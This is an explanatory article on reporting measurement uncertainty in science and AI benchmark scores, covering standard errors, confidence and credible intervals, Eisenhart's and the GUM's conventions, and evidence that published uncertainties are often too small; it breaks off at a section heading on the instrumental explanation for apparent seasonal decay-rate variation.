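# Reporting uncertainty and prior assumptions in published measurements and AI evaluations

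## What does a statement of uncertainty tell the reader?

Measurement uncertainty is the doubt that remains about the value of a quantity after someone has measured it. Scientists usually publish it next to the result, as in a length of 12.0 ± 0.3 millimetres or a poll with a margin of error of three points. Test results for artificial intelligence (AI) systems are also uncertain. Testers give a model a fixed set of questions, called a benchmark, and report the share it answers correctly, but that share would have been slightly different with other questions of the same kind.

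The figure after the "±" can stand for several different quantities, though readers tend to take it as a plain margin for error. Each quantity rests on assumptions that the author may not have stated.

Two small examples introduce the vocabulary. In the first, a radiation counter runs for ten minutes with no sample in front of it and records 200 counts, or 20 a minute. Physicists call these counts the background, and they come from cosmic rays, the electronics and traces of radioactivity in the surroundings. *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the example by the chemist Lloyd Currie that these numbers come from. The detector in his example registers 10% of the decays in a source. In the second, an AI model answers 80 of 100 benchmark questions correctly.

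### Spread, standard error and bias

Suppose the operator of the counter records each minute's count separately and gets 17, 24, 20, 15 and so on, with an average of 20. The standard deviation is the typical spread of single measurements around their average. For events that arrive randomly and independently, it is the square root of the expected count, which is about 4.5 for one minute and about 14 for all ten. Counting experiments are convenient because a single count already gives an estimate of its own random scatter.

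The standard error is the typical amount by which a reported average or rate would vary if somebody repeated the whole measurement. For an average of ten one-minute counts, it is 4.5 divided by the square root of 10, or 1.4 counts a minute. From the same ten minutes of data, the operator could correctly print "20 ± 4.5" to describe individual minutes or "20 ± 1.4" to describe the average. If the counter ran for 1,000 minutes, the 4.5 would stay the same and the 1.4 would shrink to 0.14. For this reason, the author checklist printed with *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), a machine-learning paper, includes an instruction to make clear which of the two an error bar shows.

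The standard error of the AI score is calculated the same way. If each right answer counts as 1 and each wrong one as 0, the standard deviation of the single answers is the square root of 0.8 × 0.2, which is 0.4. Dividing this by the square root of 100, the number of questions, gives a standard error of 0.04, or 4 percentage points. With 400 questions, it would be 2 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, worked out how to apply this kind of statistics to language models in general.

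The calculation behind those 4 points treats the 100 questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions, and the model's "true rate" is the share it would get right over the whole pool. Few benchmark reports state this assumption. NIST published guidance on the statistics of AI benchmarks in 2026, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* lists implicit assumptions among the shortcomings the guidance addresses.

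Standard deviation and standard error both describe random error. Systematic error, or bias, shifts repeated measurements in the same direction. The vocabulary of the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines it as the component of error that, in repeated measurements, "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". If the counter registers 8% of decays but the operator believes it registers 10%, every activity the operator calculates will be 20% too low, however long the counter runs. If the benchmark's answer key has five wrong entries, all five remain when the test is rerun. An operator who knows about a bias can correct for it, but a constant bias can't be detected from the scatter of the readings, so a badly wrong result can have a very small standard error.

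### What the 95% refers to

Authors often report a 95% confidence interval, usually calculated as the result plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For the AI model, this gives 80% ± 7.8 percentage points, or about 72% to 88%.

The 95% describes the method for computing intervals rather than any single interval. NIST's *What are confidence intervals?*, a page in its handbook for engineers, explains that if you sample the same population many times and compute an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals will contain the true value. Statisticians call that percentage the coverage. For the AI model, if many testers each drew a fresh set of 100 questions from the pool, their scores and intervals would vary, but about 95% of the intervals would include the model's true rate.

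A 95% confidence interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true rate 95% of the time. That doesn't imply a 95% probability that the true rate lies in one particular interval, such as 72% to 88%. Suppose the same model had answered 2,000 other questions from the same pool a week earlier and got 60% of them right. The standard error of that larger test is about 1 point, so the true rate is almost certainly close to 60%, and the interval from 72% to 88% is almost certainly one of the 5 in 100 that miss. A person who knows about the earlier test should therefore give this interval a probability far below 95%, even though the method still has 95% coverage.

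The gap can exist even without an earlier test. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) uses an old example from the statistical literature about a lost submersible. The craft is 10 metres long, with a rescue hatch at its exact middle. Two bubbles rise from random points along the hull, and the rescuers must use them to locate the hatch. One valid procedure takes the stretch between the two bubbles. Each bubble is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch, so the two will straddle it half the time, and the stretch between them is a 50% confidence interval.

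If the bubbles surface at 0.5 and 9.5 metres, one came from near the bow and the other from near the stern, because they are 9 metres apart and the hull is only 10 metres long. The hatch must then be between 4.5 and 5.5 metres, so the "50%" interval is certain to contain it. When the bubbles surface half a metre apart, intervals made in this way contain the hatch only about 5% of the time. The average over all possible pairs of bubbles is 50%. That is the right number before any bubbles appear, but it no longer describes the rescuers' situation once they can see how far apart the bubbles are.

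Jerzy Neyman, who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, asked whether the stated probability applies to an interval already computed from a sample. Morey and colleagues quote his answer, which was "obviously in the negative". He offered the method as a rule of behaviour, under which researchers act as if the true value is in the interval and, over a long career, are wrong at a rate they chose in advance.

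Many researchers misread statements of uncertainty. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found misreadings in every group, including statisticians. In the best-known test of how people interpret confidence intervals, Rink Hoekstra and colleagues gave 562 Dutch students and researchers six statements about a fictitious interval from 0.1 to 0.4. All six were false by the strict definition of a confidence interval. About 2% of the participants marked all six as false, and experience made practically no difference.

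The 2% figure probably exaggerates how much harm the confusion does. One of the six statements was that a reader may be "95% confident" of finding the true mean inside the professor's interval, which is close to what several textbooks teach. The psychologists Jeff Miller and Rolf Ulrich objected that respondents may have read such sentences in a correct sense. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) replied in *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals* that nothing in the survey data supports this, though they were defending their own survey. The confusion still looks real, since Lytsy and colleagues report that only 12% to 46% of American medical residents and nursing teachers correctly answered differently worded questions on confidence intervals.

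According to the review, about 83% of repeat results fall inside the 95% interval from the first run, although many researchers expect about 95% to do so. In the AI example, the first and second scores each have a standard error of 4 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 5.7 points (4 times the square root of 2). A margin of 7.8 points covers only about 83% of such differences. A model that scores 80% today and 71% on a fresh set of questions next week has not necessarily got worse.

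### Priors, posteriors and likelihood ratios

Most readers want to know the probability that the true value lies in the printed range. Calculating it also requires a prior, which is the probability someone assigns to each possible value before considering the data. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the data to produce the posterior. The Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2024), a standard reference for physicists, describes the posterior as a degree of belief in a hypothesis given the data. A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability.

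If the analyst starts by treating every true rate from 0% to 100% as equally probable, the 80 correct answers give a 95% credible interval of about 71% to 87%, almost the same as the confidence interval. In easy cases like this one, the common misreading makes almost no difference, which may be part of why it persists. But if the analyst starts from a prior equivalent to having already seen the model get 70 of 100 similar questions right, the interval is roughly 69% to 80%. The test data are identical in both calculations, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

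The main complaint against credible intervals is that two honest analysts can publish different ones from the same data. The statistician Arthur Bowley had the opposite complaint when Neyman presented his theory of confidence intervals. He asked whether the new "confidence" was a "confidence trick", because people need to know the chance that the true value lies within the limits, and he saw no way to get it without some prior judgement. Neyman's method needs no prior because it does not give that chance. Some intervals don't fit neatly into either category. A passage on measurement uncertainty in a paper by Stoudt, Pintar and Possolo avoids the term "confidence interval" because it has a strict statistical meaning that applies only under certain conditions. One condition is that every component of the uncertainty comes from statistical analysis of observations.

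Sometimes the question is whether an effect exists at all, and then the likelihood ratio is the handier tool. It is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Put a sample in front of the counter, run it for ten minutes, and suppose it records 230 counts. To keep the arithmetic simple, allow only two possibilities: the sample is inert, and the expected count is 200, or it is radioactive enough to add 30, and the expected count is 230. A result of exactly 230 is about 8.5 times more probable in the second case. The rule for updating is short:

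posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

If the sample is a rock from a district where half the rocks are radioactive at this level, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and the posterior odds are 8.5 to 1, or a probability of about 90%. If it comes from a batch of glass in which one piece in a thousand is radioactive at this level, the same 230 counts give a probability of just under 1%. The counter worked equally well in both cases, and a reader given only the count and its standard error can't tell which case applies.

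### Lindstrom's complaint

*Believable Statements of Uncertainty and Believable Science* (2017), a short paper for radiochemists by Richard Lindstrom of NIST, starts from two 1968 papers that he thinks should have ended ambiguous uncertainty statements in published data. Churchill Eisenhart called for statistically meaningful numbers, and Currie showed how widely definitions of the detection limit differed. Lindstrom then describes three later episodes in which, he argues, prior probability was neglected: cold fusion (the claim of nuclear fusion in a tabletop apparatus), radioactive decay at a variable rate, and "piezonuclear" reactions, which pressure or ultrasound supposedly sets off. He concludes that uncertainty depends on scientific as well as statistical judgement.

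This position is in some tension with the version of the abstract on NIST's website, where Lindstrom repeats a mentor's advice to "believe your data" and adds that it is wrong to impose preconceptions on them. A prior is a preconception expressed as a number. Publishing the likelihood ratio of 8.5 separately from the prior partly resolves this, because the author then imposes nothing on the data, and a reader who thinks the effect far less plausible can multiply the ratio by different odds.

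This solves the problem only partly, because the 8.5 also depends on assumptions. The same abstract cites Currie's remark that the number of degrees of freedom in any measurement campaign is really negative, since there are more variables than anyone knows about. In the counter example, the ratio of 8.5 holds if the background was still 200 while the sample was in place. If the background had risen unnoticed to 215, the correct ratio would be about 1, and the 230 counts would be no evidence either way.

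## Why is a plus-or-minus figure ambiguous?

A reader cannot tell from "12.0 ± 0.3 millimetres" alone what the 0.3 represents. Churchill Eisenhart, a statistician at the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), listed several conflicting readings of the form "a ± b" in *Expression of the Uncertainties of Final Results* (*Science*, 1968) and said that examples of each could be found in the journals of the day. He advised scientists to keep the form out of abstracts and summaries and never to use it elsewhere without an explanation.

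Many readers, he wrote, take b as an outer bound on the error of a. Others take it as the standard error and would allow for an error of at least three times b. Some take it as the probable error, an older measure that the actual error has an even chance of exceeding, equal to about two-thirds of a standard error. They would allow for at least four times b. Still others think b describes the scatter of single readings rather than the reliability of their average.

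The table applies these interpretations to 12.0 ± 0.3. The last row assumes 12.0 is an average of 100 readings, so its standard error is 0.03, and allows three standard errors.

| What the 0.3 mm stands for | Range to allow for the true length |
|---|---|
| Outer bound on the error | 11.7 to 12.3 mm |
| Standard error of the average | 11.1 to 12.9 mm |
| Probable error of the average | 10.8 to 13.2 mm |
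| Standard deviation of single readings | 11.91 to 12.09 mm |

The widest range is 13 times as wide as the narrowest. Suppose a second laboratory, with much better equipment, measures the same part and gets 12.5 mm. If the 0.3 was an outer bound, the first laboratory made a mistake. If it was a standard error, the two results differ by 1.7 standard errors, which is unremarkable. If it was the standard deviation of single readings, they differ by nearly 17 standard errors.

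### Four kinds of statement

Eisenhart wanted authors to describe the uncertainty in a sentence. The right sentence depends on which errors are large enough to matter to someone using the result. He separated systematic error from random error, which he called imprecision. Each may or may not be negligible, so there are four cases.

When both are negligible, the author rounds the result to the correct digits and states that they are correct. His example is a list of wavelengths of mercury light, "correct to eight significant figures". By convention, readers assume a bare number is accurate to within half a unit in its last digit, but they may wonder whether the author forgot to mention a larger error.

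When only systematic error matters, one bound is enough, such as "not in error by more than" so many units. An author who partly guessed the bound should add a word like "believed" or "estimated", and should state that the imprecision is negligible. Eisenhart allowed "a ± b" only when systematic error alone matters, and only in a table with a note on what b means. He objected to "the accuracy is 5 percent" because it literally describes a very inaccurate result.

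When only imprecision matters, the author gives the standard error and states that systematic error is negligible. When both matter, the author gives a separate number for each. The author may add an overall figure, but it should be at least the systematic bound plus three standard errors. For a speed with a standard error of 1.5 km/s and a systematic bound of 0.7 km/s, the minimum is 0.7 + 3 × 1.5 = 5.2 km/s. A standard error estimated from only ten readings could easily be too small, so in that case Eisenhart replaced the 3 with 4.3, which raised the overall figure to about 7 km/s.

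He might write the 12.0 ± 0.3 as "12.0 mm, with a standard error of 0.05 mm and a systematic error believed to be less than 0.15 mm". The total is still 0.3, but the reader can now see that taking more readings would reduce only the part that comes from the standard error.

He also wanted people who quote others' results to repeat the original author's interpretation of the uncertainty, or to say that its meaning is unknown if they can't find one. He thought this might push authors to be more explicit.

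Harry Ku, a colleague at the Bureau, published a companion paper the same year with an 18-entry table of ways to express imprecision alone. Ku also argued against merging the components of uncertainty into one number, because users can combine separate components themselves but cannot recover them from a combined figure. The National Bureau of Standards reprinted both papers in 1983 with a postscript from 1980 by Eisenhart and Ronald Collé. They conceded that large compilations of data have no room for every detail, and that many users rightly believe the person who made the measurement is best placed to combine the errors.

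They also admitted that no method of combining them is clearly superior. For example, a result might have a standard error of 1 unit and five sources of systematic error, each with a bound of 1 unit. Adding the five bounds to 1.96 standard errors gives ±7.0. Squaring the standard error and the five bounds, adding the squares and taking the square root gives ±2.4. The rationale for this method is that five errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. A third method, associated with Germany's national metrology institute, treats all values inside each bound as equally probable. It gives ±3.3 or ±4.9, depending on whether the author multiplies by 2 or by 3 at the end. All these figures describe the same measurement, so even an "overall uncertainty" needs a note on how the author calculated it.

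### How researchers read error bars

A chart shows "± b" as a bar drawn through a point, and the bar is ambiguous in the same way. *Error bars in experimental biology*, by Cumming, Fidler and Vaux, distinguishes descriptive bars, which show the spread of the data, from inferential bars, which are for comparing groups and shrink as the sample grows. *Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty* (2020) mentions four common lengths for bars around an average: 1 or 1.96 standard errors and 1 or 1.96 standard deviations. With 100 readings, the longest of these is almost 20 times the shortest.

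In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) tested whether published scientists can use error bars. They invited researchers who had published in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medical journals to a website that displayed two averages with error bars. The 473 people who responded were asked to move the averages until they were just "statistically significantly different", meaning far enough apart that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than 5% of the time if the true averages were equal.

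The right answer depends on the type of bar. For two independent groups of the same size and spread, the averages have to be about 2.8 standard errors apart. If each bar extends one standard error from its average, there should be a gap of about three-quarters of a standard error between the ends of the bars. If the bars show 95% confidence intervals, they should overlap by more than half the length of one arm. Belia and colleagues concluded that many respondents had severe misconceptions about this and did not adequately distinguish the two types of bar.

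Many respondents also failed to consider whether the two averages were independent. When the same patients are measured before and after a treatment, the comparison depends on how much each patient changed, which the bars on the two averages don't show. The respondents were volunteers, so the study can't establish the exact rate of error in the profession. But they had all published research, and people who felt confused by statistics were probably less likely to take part.

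The survey described in the previous section, with six false statements about a professor's interval, is harder to interpret. Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues gave it to 442 psychology students and 120 researchers (*Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, 2014). First-year students with no training in statistical inference accepted 3.5 of the six on average, and the researchers accepted 3.45. People who tossed a coin for each statement would accept three on average, and about 1.6% of them would reject all six, close to the 2% who did so in the survey. So we can't tell from the totals which people held a firm wrong belief and which were guessing, although neither group understood the interval.

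García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, argued that the survey's design may have produced the result. They repeated the survey with two extra statements that they considered correct, to compare how often people accept true and false ones. First-year students still accepted the individual false statements at rates of roughly 50% to 80%. But specialists disagree about whether one of the added statements is correct. It assigned a 95% probability to the professor's interval containing the true mean, and Lytsy and colleagues object that the standard theory doesn't support this either.

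Miller and Ulrich's objection had a similar outcome. Morey and colleagues accepted in their reply that Miller and Ulrich's alternative readings of the statements are correct, but said those readings only restate the definition of a confidence interval and give no information about where the true value is.

### Does a narrow interval mean a precise result?

Readers who know that the "±" marks a confidence interval usually take a narrow interval as a sign of precise knowledge. Morey and colleagues call this the precision fallacy, and their main example is the lost submersible from the previous section.

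The hatch is always within 5 metres of both bubbles. If they surface at 1 and 1.5 metres, the hatch could be anywhere from −3.5 to 6 metres, a 9.5-metre range. Bubbles 9 metres apart leave a range of only 1 metre, so they give the rescuers much more information.

Morey and colleagues compare four ways of making a 50% interval for the hatch's position. The first takes the midpoint between the two bubbles, plus or minus 1.46 metres, because the midpoint falls within that distance of the hatch half the time. The second takes the stretch between the bubbles. The third takes the same stretch but removes any positions that the bubbles have ruled out. The fourth takes the middle half of the positions that remain possible, which is also the credible interval for someone who initially considers every position equally probable. The table gives the width of each interval.

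| | Bubbles 0.5 m apart | Bubbles 9 m apart |
|---|---|---|
| Positions still possible for the hatch | 9.5 m | 1 m |
| Midpoint ± 1.46 m | 2.9 m | 2.9 m |
| Stretch between the bubbles | 0.5 m | 9 m |
| Same stretch, impossible positions removed | 0.5 m | 1 m |
| Middle half of the possible positions | 4.75 m | 0.5 m |

Over many rescues, each method's interval would contain the hatch half the time. Only the last method's interval gets narrower as the rescuers know more about where the hatch is. The interval between the bubbles is narrowest when they know least.

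The trimmed interval is the best of the four by the standard Neyman proposed for choosing between methods, because it includes wrong positions least often. But bubbles at 1 and 1.5 metres give a trimmed interval from 1 to 1.5 metres, and so do bubbles at −3.5 and 6 metres. The hatch is certainly inside the interval in the second case, but in the first the chance is only about 5% if all the possible positions are equally probable. A rescuer given only "50% interval, 1 to 1.5 metres" could not tell which case applied.

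The same thing happens with an interval that psychologists publish for how much of the variation in people's scores comes from the group they were in. Morey and colleagues consider an experiment with three groups of ten people whose averages are very similar. The usual software gives a 68% interval from 0 to 0.01, which suggests that the groups hardly matter, but thirty people are too few to show that. If the averages were slightly closer, the interval would have no width.

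This happens because the method keeps only the effect sizes that neither of two statistical tests rejects. When the groups are more alike than chance would normally make them, the tests reject every effect size, including zero. The matching credible interval is much wider. In a quick search, Morey and colleagues found several published papers that reported intervals from this method stuck at zero, without comment.

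### The case for confidence intervals

The strange results come from particular methods. Morey and colleagues acknowledge that for the average of data that follow a bell curve, the ordinary confidence interval has the same end points as a credible interval with a flat prior. Many common "±" figures are roughly of this kind.

The width of an interval can be misleading. In one example, a supervisor randomly splits the data from 50 participants between herself and a student. The student's half gives 52 ± 2 and the supervisor's gives 53 ± 4. The student wants her average to count for more because its interval is narrower, but the halves are the same size and come from the same experiment, so the best combined estimate is 52.5. This reasoning is correct, but the example exaggerates the problem. With normally distributed data, one interval would be twice as wide as the other in only about one such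 split in a thousand, though differences of around 20% would be common.

A defender of confidence intervals can also point out that taking the middle half of the possible positions is a valid confidence procedure that captures the hatch half the time, whatever the distance between the bubbles. On this view, the submersible example is a reason to avoid bad procedures, not to give up confidence intervals. However, I find nothing in the theory of coverage that would lead the rescuers to choose this procedure.

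The trimmed interval is better by Neyman's own standard, so anyone who prefers the other interval needs a different reason, such as wanting the width to reflect what the data show.

In criticizing confidence intervals, Morey and colleagues quote Neyman himself, along with critics who raised the problem when he first presented the theory. They don't claim to have discovered it. *The Fallacy of Placing Confidence in Bayesian Salvation* (2018), a Replication Index blog post, nevertheless mocks them with a question about prior odds, asking how probable it is that a group of psychologists discovered a fundamental flaw in confidence intervals after 80 years.

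The practical defence is stronger, because the usual alternative in journals is just the label "significant" or "not significant". Lytsy and colleagues describe work with Australian students in which 39% read a non-significant test result as "no effect", against 13% when the result came with a confidence interval. In another study, researchers compared two similar results using confidence intervals. About 95% of those who reasoned directly from the intervals recognised the similarity, against 40% of those who converted them back into "significant" or "not significant". The participants chose how to reason, so some of that gap may reflect differences between the people in each group.

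Confidence intervals are still hard to put into words. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* contains the complaint that an interval's meaning becomes impossible to describe once actual numbers replace the formula. Some statisticians want to rename it a "compatibility interval", meaning the range of values compatible with the data if the model's assumptions hold. The new name at least avoids implying confidence, and it reminds readers that the interval depends on assumptions.

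### Does stating uncertainty cost trust?

Some scientists and officials also worry that admitting any uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, describe this as a tacit assumption with little evidence behind it. As an example of the harm that omitting uncertainty can do, they cite the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons, which left out or weakened warnings in the original intelligence assessments. After the invasion, investigators found no active weapons of mass destruction, and an official review called the missing warnings a serious weakness.

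*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports the same group's next four experiments, run online with 4,249 people, and a trial on the BBC News website. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also saw a range, "minimum 1,413,000 to maximum 1,555,000", or a sentence saying that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

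Average trust in the number was 4.52 without any uncertainty, 4.31 with the range, and 3.51 with the sentence. The difference between the first two is small enough to be chance. When the researchers pooled all four experiments, they found that a range reduced trust in the number by about 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for the sentence. A range barely changed trust in the people behind the number. Some loss of trust in the number is reasonable, since a reader who had assumed that the figure was exact has just learned that it isn't.

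In the BBC trial, 1,531 readers of a live news story saw the unemployment rate given as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimate with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Readers who saw the range considered the figure less certain, but they trusted it and the statisticians about as much as the other readers did. The trial's readers already thought well of the statisticians, so the result is weaker evidence about how a hostile audience would respond. In the online experiment on migration, a more divisive subject, people's attitudes to immigration did not change how they responded to the uncertainty.

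The "±" did somewhat worse than a written-out range at keeping readers' trust. One experiment described a fall in unemployment of 116,000 either as "116,000 (±99,000)" or with a "range between 17,000 and 215,000". The limits are identical, but only the "±" version significantly reduced trust in the number compared with giving no uncertainty. That loss did not recur in the later experiment on migration, so the evidence against the symbol is weak. The word "estimated" did not reduce trust in either the unemployment experiment or the BBC trial, but readers in the unemployment experiment didn't take it as a sign of uncertainty.

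When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, people's ratings of how uncertain the number was did not change significantly. The readers had no context for judging whether a range was wide or narrow, and they seem to have noticed the range without making much use of its size.

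## Which errors does an interval leave out?

A constant bias doesn't show up in the scatter of repeated readings, so an interval calculated from that scatter leaves it out. Taking more data can make such an interval less trustworthy, because the interval shrinks around the wrong value.

### More data, same bias

Suppose the operator of the radiation counter believes it registers 10% of the decays in a source, when it actually registers 9.8%. The source undergoes 10,000 decays a minute. The counter records about 980 of them, and the operator divides by 0.10 and reports about 9,800. The table shows the effect of counting for longer, with background counts left out.

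| Counting time | Standard error | Typical 95% interval | Share of such intervals containing 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 313 | 9,190 to 10,410 | 90% |
| 10 minutes | 99 | 9,610 to 9,990 | 48% |
| 100 minutes | 31 | 9,740 to 9,860 | almost none |
| 1,000 minutes | 10 | 9,780 to 9,820 | none |

The typical size of the total error is √(bias² + standard error²). Here it falls from 371 decays a minute after one minute of counting to 202 after 100 minutes, and further counting cannot bring it below the bias of 200. An unsuitable harness (the software, prompts and tools through which an AI model takes a test) can bias a benchmark score in the same way.

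Scientists sometimes know the direction of a bias without knowing its size. In a dispute over the half-life of polonium-209, critics worried that the radioactive sources were losing material. *On the 209Po half-life error and its confirmation* replies that such losses would make the activity fall faster, so the true half-life would be even longer than the measured one. This would strengthen the experimenters' conclusion.

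### How the GUM combines errors

*Statistics and Measurements*, a history of statistical work at NIST, credits Eisenhart with the principle that a statement of uncertainty should include any possible source of bias. He wanted authors to state the bias separately, but most laboratories now follow the international *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM) and combine all the components of uncertainty into one figure.

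The GUM classifies components of uncertainty by how the scientist estimates them. Type A estimates come from the statistical analysis of repeated readings, and Type B estimates come from anything else, such as a calibration certificate, a manufacturer's specification or experience with similar equipment. The scientist expresses each component as a standard deviation, called its standard uncertainty. If the scientist knows only that an error lies within certain limits, the usual practice is to treat every value between them as equally probable and divide half the distance between the limits by √3.

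Suppose the operator counts for 100 minutes, which gives a standard error of 0.32% (Type A). The calibration certificate guarantees the counter's efficiency to within 3%, and the position of the sample could change the result by up to 1% (both Type B). Dividing by √3 gives 1.73% and 0.58%. The combined standard uncertainty is

√(0.32² + 1.73² + 0.58²) = 1.85%

The operator then multiplies this uncertainty by a coverage factor, usually written k, to get a wider range called the expanded uncertainty. With k = 2, the result is 9,800 ± 3.7%, or about 9,440 to 10,160, which includes the true value. Counting for 1,000 minutes would barely change the 3.7%.

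If the combined error follows a bell curve, k = 2 corresponds to roughly 95%. Readers need k to recover the standard uncertainty, and the international recommendations that preceded the GUM already required authors to state it. *Bridging heat-flow and guarded-heater methods for thermoelectric module efficiency evaluation*, a 2026 paper on devices that turn heat into electricity, uses this method. The researchers took the heat input from five repeats per condition (Type A) and converted a tolerance on the position of the temperature sensors into a standard uncertainty (Type B). They reported an expanded uncertainty of 1.4% and stated that k was 2.

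### The objection to treating both kinds alike

In *Two Theories of Experimental Error* (1987), A. R. Colclough of Britain's National Physical Laboratory objected to this approach while it was still new. The error in the counter's efficiency is an unknown constant of that experiment, so in Colclough's view it has no spread, and taking the square root of a sum of squares makes no sense for it. Because several constant errors could all act in the same direction, Colclough would add their limits together.

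If the counter's efficiency is off by the full 3% and the sample position by the full 1% in the same direction, the result is wrong by 4%. The expanded uncertainty is only 3.7%, so nearly every interval from a 1,000-minute count would miss the true value, despite the nominal 95% coverage. Adding the two limits to three standard errors, as Eisenhart's rule requires, gives about 5% for the 100-minute count and 4.3% for the 1,000-minute count, and both are wide enough to include the true value.

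A supporter of the GUM would answer that the probability describes what the operator knows. On this view, a Type B component is a prior, and both errors are unlikely to be at their limits in the same direction. Colclough replied that assigning equal probabilities out of ignorance does not make them true of the apparatus. He thought a laboratory's bounds should nearly always contain the true value when others faithfully repeat the experiment.

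He accepted that scientists often label an error systematic when it is partly random. If someone estimates the average score of a die from 100 throws and a friend makes one of them, nobody would treat the friend's throw as a special source of bias. Similarly, if a laboratory picks its instrument at random from a batch with varied errors, the instrument's error counts as random, even though it stays fixed during the experiment. It is then legitimate to combine the errors by adding their squares. Colclough's objection is strongest where no such batch exists, as with a flawed theoretical correction that everyone uses.

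### How often stated uncertainties prove too small

Researchers can check judgements about error by comparing old results with later, better ones. Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff did this in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (1986) and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 ± 4 km/s. The value used today is 299,792.458 km/s, so his error was about four times the uncertainty he stated. Henrion and Fischhoff compared this pattern with the overconfidence that psychologists find when people estimate probabilities.

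David Bailey's *Not Normal* (2017) covers 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, nuclear and particle physics, and comparisons between laboratories. If the errors followed a bell curve and researchers had estimated their size correctly, two results would differ by five or more standard errors about once in 1.7 million comparisons. Bailey found such disagreements were up to 100,000 times as common. Some of the excess in medicine may reflect real differences between groups of patients, but such differences can't explain why measurements of a particle's mass disagree.

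Modest doubt about the size of a systematic error is enough to produce disagreements like these. *Errors on Errors* (Cowan, 2021) describes a model in which the scientist's estimate of a systematic uncertainty may itself be wrong, typically by a fraction r. The model replaces the bell curve with a wider-tailed curve, Student's t, with 1/(2r²) degrees of freedom. If r is 50%, the curve has 2 degrees of freedom. Where the systematic error dominates, an interval of ±1.96 standard uncertainties then contains the true value 81% of the time instead of 95%, and errors of more than five standard uncertainties occur about 4% of the time.

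Scientists may also stop looking for errors once a result agrees with their expectations. Segev BenZvi's lecture notes for *Physics 403* illustrate this "stopping bias" with a 1915 experiment by Einstein and de Haas, who measured a number called g, which relates the magnetism of a material to the motion of its electrons. Classical theory predicted 1, and they reported 1.02 ± 0.10. The correct value is about 2, so their error was nearly ten times the uncertainty they stated. Later experimenters' results moved closer to 2 as they reduced the systematic errors.

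Understated uncertainties also affect other people's work, because compilers of reference values usually give more weight to results with smaller uncertainties. *A case of understated uncertainties in half-life measurements* concerns a widely cited 1980 paper by Houtermans and colleagues. The uncertainties stated in that paper may be too small by a factor of ten, and the problem has carried over into the reference half-lives that other scientists use.

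### Currie's negative degrees of freedom

A measurement's degrees of freedom are roughly the number of independent readings minus the number of unknowns the scientist estimates from them. Estimating one average from ten readings leaves nine degrees of freedom. If there are more unknowns than readings, the number is negative, and many combinations of values for the unknowns fit the data equally well.

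According to Currie's remark about unknown variables, which Lindstrom cites, every real measurement is in this position. The nine in the example is correct only if the average is the only unknown. But the room may have been warmer during the sixth reading, and the supply voltage may have dropped during the eighth. Another reading doesn't help much, because it adds its own unknown temperature and voltage. Currie was not offering a formula, and nobody can calculate how negative the number is.

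The thermoelectric researchers, by contrast, followed a common convention and gave their Type B components an infinite number of degrees of freedom. In Cowan's formula, this means setting r to zero, which assumes that the scientist's judgement of how large the error might be is exactly right. Currie's remark is a reason to doubt both that assumption and the completeness of the list of components. One remedy is to measure the same thing with different equipment, because two instruments are unlikely to share all the same hidden variables.

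### Does the Sun change radioactive decay?

The claim that radioactive decay varies with the seasons depends on whether the experimenters accounted for other variables that could affect their counts. Between 1982 and 1986, David Alburger and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory measured the decay of silicon-32, which has a half-life of about 172 years. They alternated it with chlorine-36, which decays so slowly that its activity is practically constant. If the detector drifted, both counts should change together and their ratio should stay the same. But the ratio rose and fell each year, by about 0.3% from peak to trough.

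Ephraim Fischbach and Jere Jenkins of Purdue University came across this result in 2006, according to Physics World's *The mystery of the varying nuclear decay* (2008). They later found a similar cycle in 15 years of radium-226 data from the PTB, Germany's national metrology institute. In *Evidence for Correlations Between Nuclear Decay Rates and Earth-Sun Distance* (2008), they and their colleagues argued that both cycles followed the distance between the Earth and the Sun. They proposed solar neutrinos, particles that rarely interact with matter, as the cause. They also reported a dip in the decay rate of manganese-54 during a solar flare in December 2006.

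Those who proposed that decay rates vary had another explanation for the record of overconfident intervals. If the rates vary with solar activity, two laboratories could publish different half-lives for the same nuclide (a kind of atomic nucleus) because the Sun was more active during one experiment, without either laboratory having underestimated its errors.

The effect would be very large for neutrinos. The number reaching the Earth changes by about 7% between the closest and farthest points of its orbit. If that changes the decay rate by 0.3%, and the relationship is linear, solar neutrinos must account for about 4% of the decay rate. The timing is also wrong, because the neutrino flow peaks around 3 January and the silicon counts peak around 1 March.

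### The instrumental explanation

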